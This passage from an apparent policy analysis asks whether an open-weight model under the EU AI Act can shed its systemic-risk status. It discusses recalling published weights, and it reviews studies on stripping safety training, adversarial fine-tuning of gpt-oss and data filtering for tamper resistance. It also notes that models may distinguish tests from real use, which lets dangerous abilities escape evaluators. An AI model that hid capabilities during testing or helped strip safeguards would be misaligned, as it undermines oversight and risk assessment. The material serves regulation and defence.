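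A negotiated solution may be more practical. Under Article 93, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For a published model, useful commitments would cover what the provider still controls, such as issuing a corrected version, helping hosts recognise copies of the old one, or withholding its successor's weights until outside testers have examined the new model.

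### How much access a removal takes away

Removing a published model can still limit access to it. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model "much less accessible", even though no reliable method stops people from using and sharing existing copies. The effect depends on how people get and maintain the model and what machines they need to run it.

Large hosting sites are the most promising point of control, because most people do not keep a private archive of weights and many never look beyond the first download page they find. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining means of control after release. The hashes that help people find deleted models can also help a host block them, since the host can compare the hash of each new upload with those of forbidden files. Even a slight change to the file defeats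 this check. Tse and colleagues describe more robust techniques that infer a variant's original model or embed an identifying mark in the weights, but they note that a determined person can defeat these as well.

An abandoned model also becomes less convenient to use. Its provider no longer corrects it, and the software around it may stop supporting it or, as with Stable Diffusion, may rely on a page that no longer exists. Businesses that need support and security fixes will tend to switch to a newer model. This reduces ordinary use, but people who want the old version for its particular faults have good reason to keep using it.

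Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. The memory needed just to hold the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used for each, divided by eight. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about one billion parameters, so at 16 bits each it needs roughly 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 gigabytes at 16 bits, or 60 gigabytes if compressed to 4 bits. For a trillion parameters, the figures are 2,000 and 500 gigabytes. A high-end gaming graphics card has about 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model needs a large server or a group of machines even after heavy compression. Z.AI has already publicly released such a model.

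However, people can rent that hardware or buy access from somebody who runs the model. Much of the everyday use of a very large model probably passes through commercial hosting companies, which are visible businesses with reputations to protect. If they all agreed to drop the model, most of its users would lose access to it. That would be a much larger effect than Runway's deletion had on Stable Diffusion, whose users could run it at home.

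But these obstacles are smallest for well-resourced actors, from whom Tse and colleagues expect most deliberate misuse of frontier models. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can keep a copy on its own servers indefinitely, even if casual users give up when the download page disappears. Removing a model may therefore considerably reduce its reach in the EU market but do little about its most dangerous uses. The Act's definition of systemic risk takes both reach and dangerous uses into account.

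It is harder to say how large these effects are. The Runway case shows that exact copies survived and that new users could still find them, but not how many people used the model before and after the deletion. The monthly figure for gpt-oss-120b counts downloads from one site. Tse and colleagues give no figures for the hardware barrier they describe, and the memory calculation above gives only a minimum, without the cost of running the model at a useful speed. Casper and colleagues explain that good numbers are hard to get because people use open-weight models in so many separate places that researchers struggle to track their spread.

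A provider that wants to be able to recall a model must arrange this before publishing the weights. It can begin with a controlled download for approved users, as Tse and colleagues suggest, so that it at least knows whom to ask for deletion. They also describe research on encrypting a model's parameters so that it runs only on hardware with an authorised key. A provider might then be able to disable copies by withholding the key, but nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model, and a model that needs the provider's permission to run would hardly be open-weight in the ordinary sense.

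The first step of the argument therefore holds in its strict form. Once the public has downloaded usable weights, the provider cannot recall or disable every copy, even if the Commission requests it under Article 93. But access can still decline, because the provider, the large hosts and the commercial hosting companies can together make a published model much harder for most people to use, especially if it is very large, while the most capable and determined users keep it.

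## How much a model can change after its weights are released

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can modify the model, even after the provider withdraws it. Step 2 of the argument for permanent status relies on this fact, but a regulator can't infer from it how much more dangerous the model can become. The step also treats three changes as one, although they have different consequences.

People can remove a released model's safeguards and use abilities that the safeguards blocked. They can also train the model further to give it abilities it lacked. Without changing the weights, they can get more out of the model by connecting it to better tools and software or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. The table shows what each change means for a capability assessment the Commission makes on the day it designates a model.

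| Change | Effect on the assessment | Does it affect closed models too? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | None, if the evaluators tested the model without its refusals. Otherwise their score was too low from the start. | Users can sometimes trick a closed model into answering, but they cannot alter it. |
| Adding abilities | The assessment can become outdated. How far depends on the modifier's money, skill and data. | Only if the provider does the training or lets customers do it. |
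| Better use of the same weights | The assessment can become outdated although nobody has touched the model. | Yes, though the provider can refuse to connect new tools. |

### Abilities hidden behind refusals

In many of the studies Casper and colleagues review, people with a model's weights undid its safety training with little effort. Classification also disregards safeguards, so the Commission's evaluators should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

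Testing the public version of a model can give a badly misleading score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about what it knew. A version that the researchers had adapted to be as capable as possible in biology beat their approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. They attribute the improvement partly to the missing refusals and partly to greater ability.

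This error probably grows with the size of the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards in two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The gap was wider in the larger models. A larger model generally knows more, so its refusals can conceal more, and testing with the refusals in place would mislead evaluators most about the larger models, which are their main concern. Both families are old by the standards of late 2026, and there appears to be no comparable measurement for the current leading open-weight models.

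### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Someone who wants to add an ability to a model has to supply something the model lacks. A provider can try to make this harder through data filtering, removing text about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns the subject. Filtering is meant to increase tamper resistance, the degree to which safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights.

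*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, they dropped every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. They measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions used as a harmless stand-in for weapons-relevant knowledge. When the questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered model did no better than chance. Its general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

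Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant to this training throughout. In earlier work, safeguards added after training usually failed within several hundred steps.

They also tested ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, but a leading safeguard of the kind developers add after training quickly stopped working. This result is relevant to the accidental erosion of safeguards that Tse and colleagues describe.

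Each training attempt by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which a private person could afford to rent, and they do not claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. They expect suitable training material to be harder to get than computing power, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiment, still consider it unclear whether the need for data would hold anyone back.

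The models in this experiment were also small and deliberately uncompetitive, so the result might not carry over to a frontier model. Rathi and Radford (2026) provide some evidence on scale in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from related useful knowledge.

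Filtering worked better as the models grew. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. When they removed individual tokens instead, the factor was over 7,000. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

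The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model knows at the start, not how much more computing power a person would need to teach it medicine. In a separate test of deliberate fine-tuning, filtering was ten times more robust than a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The largest of these models was more than 500 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, so the trend would have to continue at much larger sizes to apply to the leading open-weight models.

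A weaker form of filtering had no visible effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI reused filters for hazardous content from an earlier model and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Once both models answered freely, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the material still leaves a model much to learn from, whereas the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed almost anything that looked relevant. A regulator therefore learns very little from a provider that reports only that it "filtered" its data.

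### A challenge to the filtering results

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from the missing knowledge at all. They start from the mathematical fact that neural networks with different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Two such networks can still learn a subject at different speeds when they are trained further.

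The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* were trained on biology questions for 293 steps, and the comparison was repeated with equivalent forms of each. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on questions held back from training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
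| Filtered, in a faster-learning form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a slower-learning form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The faster-learning form of the filtered model caught up completely on the training questions. The slower-learning form of the unfiltered model did slightly worse on the held-back questions than the filtered model as published. Someone who looked only at the speed of learning could have mistaken it for the filtered model.

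The filtered model did not quite catch up on the held-back questions, which better test whether a model has learned the subject or only memorised answers. Its deficit shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6. With three runs and standard deviations of up to 5 points, the remaining difference could be noise. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, which was 293 steps compared with 10,000 in the original experiment. Their result makes the earlier finding much less certain but does not show that filtering is useless.

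Rosati and colleagues' theoretical argument is more general. Let *T* be the number of training steps needed to bring a model's error on a dangerous task below a chosen level. A provider would like to use the published weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum *B*, so that *B* ≤ *T*. If *B* depends only on how much information the weights contain about the task, it is the same for every equivalent form of the model, so it cannot exceed the *T* of the form that learns fastest. The researchers construct a simple model that contains no information about its task and still learns it in one step. For models in general, then, a lack of knowledge cannot by itself guarantee slow learning.

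A provider that wants to rely on filtering has to test how quickly its model learns and look for the conditions under which it learns fastest.

### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it using documents supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An additional safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood supplied documents and further training together.

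This may matter less than it appears to, because a person who can find the right document could often read it themselves, so the model adds little. Finding the right document also takes expertise. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their field better than novices do, and that a model trained in a subject may search it better than one without that training. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. Filtering might still make a model less useful to a novice who doesn't know what to look for.

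Cybersecurity is a harder case because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skills as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A provider could remove hacking manuals from the data, but a model it wants to sell to programmers still has to learn about programming, networks and operating systems.

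The Commission's approach to classification reduces the value of filtering further. A model that never learned virology arguably lacks a capability, which is more than a mitigation, and a provider could try to rely on that. But a model can have high-impact capabilities without knowing any virology, if it matches the most advanced models in mathematics, programming and the rest. Filtering would then help the provider to reduce one risk under Article 55 while leaving the model's status as it was. (This is an inference from the Commission's guidelines.)

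### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A provider can test the most dangerous version of its model that it can build, rather than rely on a safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats analysis of the harms a model could cause after malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of worst-case risk assessment for open weights. Few developers have published such an analysis. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

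Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. That upper limit is sensible because an adversary that could build its own frontier model would have little need for anyone else's. The researchers then used OpenAI's training methods to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

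The adapted gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, then a leading closed OpenAI model, on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. In further biology tests run by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level in biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

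In cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions and tested it on a harder professional set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The models also had to break into five simulated computer networks step by step, and every model scored zero unless the testers gave hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking skill.

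If those failures come from a lack of general competence at long tasks, a later model could become much better at hacking simply by becoming better at long tasks, even if its developer had filtered every document about hacking out of its training data.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even after this adaptation, the model did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and OpenAI published the weights.

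The study is good evidence of what a capable team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. But OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the true maximum. Their training data was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used fairly simple software around the model, and they did not try training it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Because of these gaps, the true worst case is probably worse than the one they measured.

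### Better results from the same weights

The study by Wallace and colleagues also provides some of the few available measurements of how much better tools and more computation add to a fixed open-weight model. In biology, most of the adapted model's improvement came from removing the refusals and from the web browser. The researchers had trained the model to use the browser more effectively, so the gain reflects both the tool and the training. In cybersecurity, the browser hardly mattered. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%.

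More computation did little to raise the model's scores. The researchers had the model answer the same biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but its score did not rise. In cybersecurity, they tried several other methods, including having the model choose the best of several possible next actions, and none added more than four percentage points.

An attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching published software for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts. Someone breaking into a guarded network would probably want to avoid making so many, because failed attempts could alert the defenders.

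Later tools may still matter for other models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after initial training, including more computation for each answer. The gains have been especially large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to reason at length before answering, which may be why extra computation added so little. A model released without that training could have more room to improve.

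Casper and colleagues call this unused room a "capability overhang" and consider it poorly understood for open-weight models. They cite research in which a small amount of further training, combined with longer reasoning, significantly improved on a model's advertised abilities. No study appears to have tracked one published model's best achievable score over months or years as tools improve. Regulators would need that measurement most to know how long an assessment remains valid, and it would not be difficult to make, because the weights of old models are still available.

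### What a provider could show

No set of tests can prove that every possible modification of a model is harmless. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show" that a system is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators may miss dangerous abilities.

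A provider could still support the narrower claim that a specified adversary with a specified budget, using the tools available on a given date, would not get the model above a specified level. Zhang proposes describing the adversary by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, a statement that the "worst case" is acceptable has no clear meaning, because the worst case for a state laboratory is very different from the worst case for a student with a gaming computer.

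For Model M, the hypothetical open-weight model from the earlier sections, a convincing test programme would include at least the following:

- Evaluators measure M without its refusals, both with and without good tools and relevant documents.
- A skilled team trains M further in each field of concern, using several methods and trying to find the conditions under which it learns fastest.
- The team reports M's score at several levels of spending, so that readers can see whether it is still rising.
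- People outside the company carry out or check the work, and repeat it when tools improve.

Suppose that everyone accepts a biology test on which 70 points marks the level of concern. M scores 5 as published because it refuses most questions, 48 without refusals and 54 with a browser. After $100,000 of further training it scores 58, after $1 million 60, and after $3 million 61. If the margin of error is 4 points, the provider has a respectable case that M stays below 70 for an adversary with $3 million. If the last three scores had been 58, 64 and 71, the case would fail. (All these figures are invented.)

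The provider would also need to allow for improvements it had not foreseen. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious thresholds in their pre-release tests. A score of 61 might satisfy a regulator who expects tools to add 3 points over the next two years, but not one who expects them to add 10. There is currently little data to support either estimate.

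Such a programme would be expensive, and a small provider might not have the staff for it. But a request under Article 52(5) doesn't require proof about every conceivable modification. The provider might need only to show that the best modified versions fall short of the most advanced models of the day, which is easier than showing that they are harmless. (Whether the original provider answers legally for those versions is a separate question.)

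Step 2 is therefore correct about what people can do with published weights, but it doesn't show that the resulting danger is unlimited or impossible to assess. Further training and better tools can make an assessment outdated, so a provider would have to support its request with recent tests of modified versions. The Commission would have reason to doubt a request that relied only on the original model's scores.

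## Whether the risk from an unchanged model falls over time

Something can remain available without remaining dangerous. The continued availability of a published model therefore does not prove step 3 of the argument for permanent status, that the model stays at least as dangerous as it was on the day of release. A leaked password may circulate for ever but is harmless once its owner has changed it, whereas a leaked recipe for a poison works for as long as people can buy the ingredients and doctors have no antidote.

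Even if a model's weights stay the same, the harm it can do depends on what people use it for, what alternatives they have, how well their targets can protect themselves, and how many people have the skill and money to run it. Any of these can change in ways that raise or lower the risk, and better tools can improve what users get out of the same weights.

### What a model adds to existing dangers

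The marginal risk of a model is the expected harm in a world with the model minus the expected harm in the same world without it. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the risk of an open release with that of closed models and other existing technologies. Tse and colleagues consider an open model's marginal risk minimal if the model only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

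Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Two open models that were already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. Anyone who wanted this kind of help in August 2025 could therefore have downloaded a comparable model from another company. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, so a low marginal risk did not mean that the models were harmless.

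The following invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Open models A and B are equivalent, and expected harm is given in arbitrary units.

| Models available | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Only A | 10 |
| Only B | 10 |
| Both | 10 |

If model B is available, model A adds 10 − 10 = 0 units of harm. Likewise, B adds nothing if A is available. A regulator that ended a model's systemic-risk status whenever its marginal risk reached zero would end it for both, although together they add 10 − 2 = 8 units of harm.

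Suppose A came out first. Its marginal risk was 8 until B appeared and has been 0 since. A's provider could truthfully tell the Commission that A's marginal risk had fallen to 0, even though nobody would be any safer.

A regulator could avoid this by assessing equivalent models as a group, which counts the full 8 units however many models there are. Dividing the 8 units equally would work less well. A and B would each account for 4, but if a third equivalent model appeared, each share would fall to about 2.7, again without any reduction in harm.

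Even when each release does add some risk, the increase may look acceptable on its own, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each add 0.5 units add 5 in total. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to the story of the frog in slowly heating water, and recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk. If that level were 5 units, the world with A and B, at 10 units, would exceed it no matter how little either model added to the other.

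The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones rather than assessing its marginal risk, so A and B would both keep their status if they were at the frontier, however much they duplicated each other. But if a closed model overtook them, both could fall below the legal threshold, which moves with the frontier, even though the 8 units remained.

### How the same weights can cross a threshold twice

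Tse and colleagues' framework (November 2026) combines four dimensions of risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the first three but not the fourth, society's ability to cope. The table applies all four to an unchanged model in changing surroundings.

| Dimension | What it covers | What could lower the risk | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
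| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and supervision | Hospitals and banks replace it with a newer model | A company builds it into critical equipment without supervision |
| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm | Attackers lose interest and move to other tools | Cheaper hardware lets more people run it |
| Enabling capability | The most that a well-resourced actor can get out of the weights | Nothing, although a better test may show that the first estimate was too high | Fine-tuning and better tools |
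| Societal resilience | How well society withstands and recovers from harm | Software companies repair flaws, and laboratories screen orders for DNA | Governments cut budgets and trained staff leave |

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. These groups affect one another, because once a professional team publishes a version without safeguards, the number of people able to misuse the model can rise suddenly, even if hardware prices don't fall.

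A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb, so the same capability can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. Suppose the weights of Model M, the hypothetical open-weight model, stay unchanged. In 2027 an assessor rates the exposure from M at 7, when society can absorb 5, so M is above the threshold. By 2031 cheaper hardware has raised the exposure to 8, but better defences let society absorb 9, so M is below the threshold. If governments then let the defences decay until society can absorb only 7, M is above the threshold again.

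These numbers are invented, and the framework has no scale for producing them. Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The framework is also meant mainly for decisions about release. It covers models that turn out to be unacceptable after publication, when hosts and other organisations have to respond because the developer cannot reverse the release. It describes no procedure for a published model that has become safer. But it suggests that users of open models may find threats and build defences together, and that developers might then be able to raise their capability thresholds over time. This suggestion seems to assume that the danger from a given level of capability can fall.

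### Two meanings of "systemic"

Tse and colleagues leave loss-of-control and systemic risks out of the framework because, they write, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does. This could mislead a reader who knows the AI Act, because if "systemic risk" is read in the Act's sense, the claim would mean that publishing the weights hardly matters to systemic risk.

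But the framework is a companion to a more general one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, in which the word has a different meaning. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the web page for earlier versions of that document, lists misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks as separate domains. Systemic risks there come from the widespread use of AI in a society whose economy and institutions are not ready for it, and go beyond the risks posed directly by individual models' capabilities. Mass unemployment would be an example.

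The Act's definition is close to the reverse, since it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of models and so takes in biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the Chinese scheme these are misuse, which Tse and colleagues do expect open release to make harder to prevent. A provider therefore cannot cite their claim as evidence that its open model presents no systemic risk in the European sense. (The companion framework has since reached version 2.0, which may define the term differently from versions 1.0 and 1.5 on AI45Lab's page.)

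The part about loss of control is more relevant because the EU's list also includes that danger. But that part compares open release with closed release, not the present with the past. Tse and colleagues promise to add both subjects if evidence emerges that open release makes them worse.

### Adaptation and falling costs

Society can reduce the harm from a model without changing the model or limiting who has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this "adaptation" and defines it as reducing the expected negative impact of a given capability at a given level of diffusion. The definition fits open-weight models because a provider cannot recall weights it has published.

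They trace harm through three events: somebody uses a model, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Society can intervene before each one. Their example is spear phishing, fraudulent email written for a particular recipient. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so criminals send fewer messages. It can train employees to recognise the messages and limit who may open sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed. It can also place false documents among the real ones, so a successful thief gains less.

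A simple formula shows how these measures combine. If *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* the share that succeed and *L* the average loss from a success, the expected annual harm is

*H* = *N* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 100 attempts with a model, 5% succeed, and the average loss per success is €2 million. The expected harm, *H*, is €10 million. If adaptation lowers these figures to 80 attempts, 2% and €1 million, *H* falls to €1.6 million, although the criminals are using the same model. If the model then becomes so cheap to run that the number of attempts rises to 500, *H* returns to €10 million. Adaptation can therefore lower the risk from an unchanged model, but it has to keep up with growth in harmful use.

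Bernardi and colleagues draw most of their evidence that societies adapt from older dangers. In the United Kingdom, pedestrian collisions and the number of smokers both rose and then fell. Some adaptation happens by itself, they note, but planning usually helps, and speed limits and safety campaigns contributed to the fall in pedestrian deaths. They offer their AI measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. These past cases make it plausible that the risk from a published model can fall, but a provider would still need evidence about its own model.

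That evidence would be hard to produce, because nobody can observe resilience directly. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first defining the outcome, such as resilience to a particular shock, and then identifying the factors that should influence it. Researchers could measure backup systems or trained staff, for example, but they would still have to show that these predict how well a society copes with an AI-assisted attack.

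The European Commission has written that the set of systemic-risk models may change as society adapts, but it bases reassessments on Annex XIII, which has no criterion for resilience. A provider could argue that better defences have made serious harm less foreseeable, so the model no longer falls within the definition of systemic risk. Relying on that argument alone would be risky, because the Commission might disregard society's defences as it does the provider's own safeguards.

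As training becomes cheaper, more organisations can build a model equivalent to an old one, which lowers the old model's marginal risk but makes the capability more widely available. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to another estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

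As running a model becomes cheaper, more people can afford to use it and each can make more attempts. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the costs of closed models with those of later open models of similar ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference was smaller for another pair, with Claude Opus 4.6 costing $15.17 and Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 costing $6.12, about 2.5 times less.

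These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI did not use the developers' own services to run the open models, so an attacker's costs could differ. The comparison is also between different models. To learn how many more people can afford an old model, researchers would have to track the cost of running that one model for several years.

### Software can be repaired, but biological knowledge keeps

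In cybersecurity, the risk from an unchanged model can fall as defenders improve. If a published model can find a certain kind of flaw in a web server, the server's developers can run the same model, or a better one, on their own code and repair the flaws it finds. Once users install the repairs, attackers can no longer exploit those flaws, even if the model is as skilled as before. An unchanged model is also easier to prepare for than one that keeps improving, although fine-tuning and better tools still change what it can do.

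AISI describes the time between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one as preparation time for defenders. It estimates that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. By June 2028, defenders will have had tools at least as good as GLM-5.2 for almost two and a half years. If they use that time well, well-maintained software should have far fewer flaws that GLM-5.2 can exploit than it had when the model was released.

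But much software is badly maintained. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, yet it disrupted British hospitals because many of their computers didn't have the update. Some factory machines and medical devices run for decades on software that nobody updates. New software also brings new flaws, some of which an old model will be able to find. The risk may therefore fall quickly for a large bank but hardly at all for a small town's waterworks.

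Biological knowledge does not become outdated in the same way. If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the explanation will work just as well in ten years, because a software update can't protect people from a virus. Defences also take longer to build. Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines in December. That was exceptionally fast, yet more than a million people had died by then.

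Adaptation in biology has to focus on other parts of the chain. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. These would make the material harder to obtain, so they can lower the risk from every published model at once, even though the models' knowledge stays intact. The checks work well only if nearly all suppliers take part, since a determined customer needs just one that doesn't.

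The progress of other models also matters more in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker who breaks into a network is competing with its defenders, so a model that was impressive in 2026 may be ineffective against the defences of 2030. A novice who wants to make a known pathogen needs a certain level of help, and an old model that can provide it remains just as useful when better models arrive. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already troubleshoot laboratory work better than experts with doctorates. A comparison with the most advanced models, which the AI Act requires, is therefore a better guide to an ageing model's danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

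### How soon newer open models catch up

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the date and the test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. Epoch AI later used its capability index to estimate an average lag of three months, before the four-month estimate of May 2026. The lag can be longer for a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of IKEA furniture.

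AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag in cybersecurity combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

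The gap appears to have narrowed from 6 to 10 months for the open models AISI tested from the first nine months of 2025. AISI made little effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly, but the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will soon match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

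The true lag may be longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the average lag would be closer to eight months than four. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

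For an old open model, the time until a better open model replaces it also matters. Epoch's index suggests that this time can be short.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
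| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the difference between any two neighbours could be noise, but the intervals of the first and last models don't overlap. Within eleven months, DeepSeek-R1 users could download a clearly better general model. Epoch estimates that the first four models each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the Act's threshold. The Commission would therefore have to rely on a comparison whose result changes as a model ages.

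The lag between closed and open models matters because the Act's comparison includes closed models, while attackers may want a model they can run without supervision. Suppose a closed model clearly overtakes Model M in January 2028. M may then no longer count as one of the most advanced models, but it can still be the most dangerous one that anybody can download. If open models lag by four months, one that matches the closed model appears around May 2028, and M's marginal risk drops. If they lag by two years, M could be far behind the legal standard and still have most of its marginal risk until January 2030.

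A short lag therefore helps a provider show that its old model adds little risk. But it is bad for everyone else, because M's marginal risk falls only when a more capable model has become just as freely available. Defenders also have less time to prepare for each new generation of open models.

Even then, a newer model may not replace M for every user. If it needs a large server and M runs on a single workstation, people who can't afford the server may keep using M. A newer model that leads in mathematics may be no better than M at laboratory troubleshooting, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. M's provider would therefore have to name a newer model that the same people could obtain, afford and use for the same harmful task. The Commission could accept that comparison and still ask how much harm the two models make possible together.

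## What designation requires of a provider that no longer controls the model

As long as a published model has systemic-risk status, its provider owes every duty in Article 55, even though the provider cannot see or change most copies. The Act has no lighter version of these duties for open weights. Article 55, as given in the online copy *EU AI Act*, requires the provider to test the model with "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from the model's use, and the article does not limit this to use on the provider's own servers.

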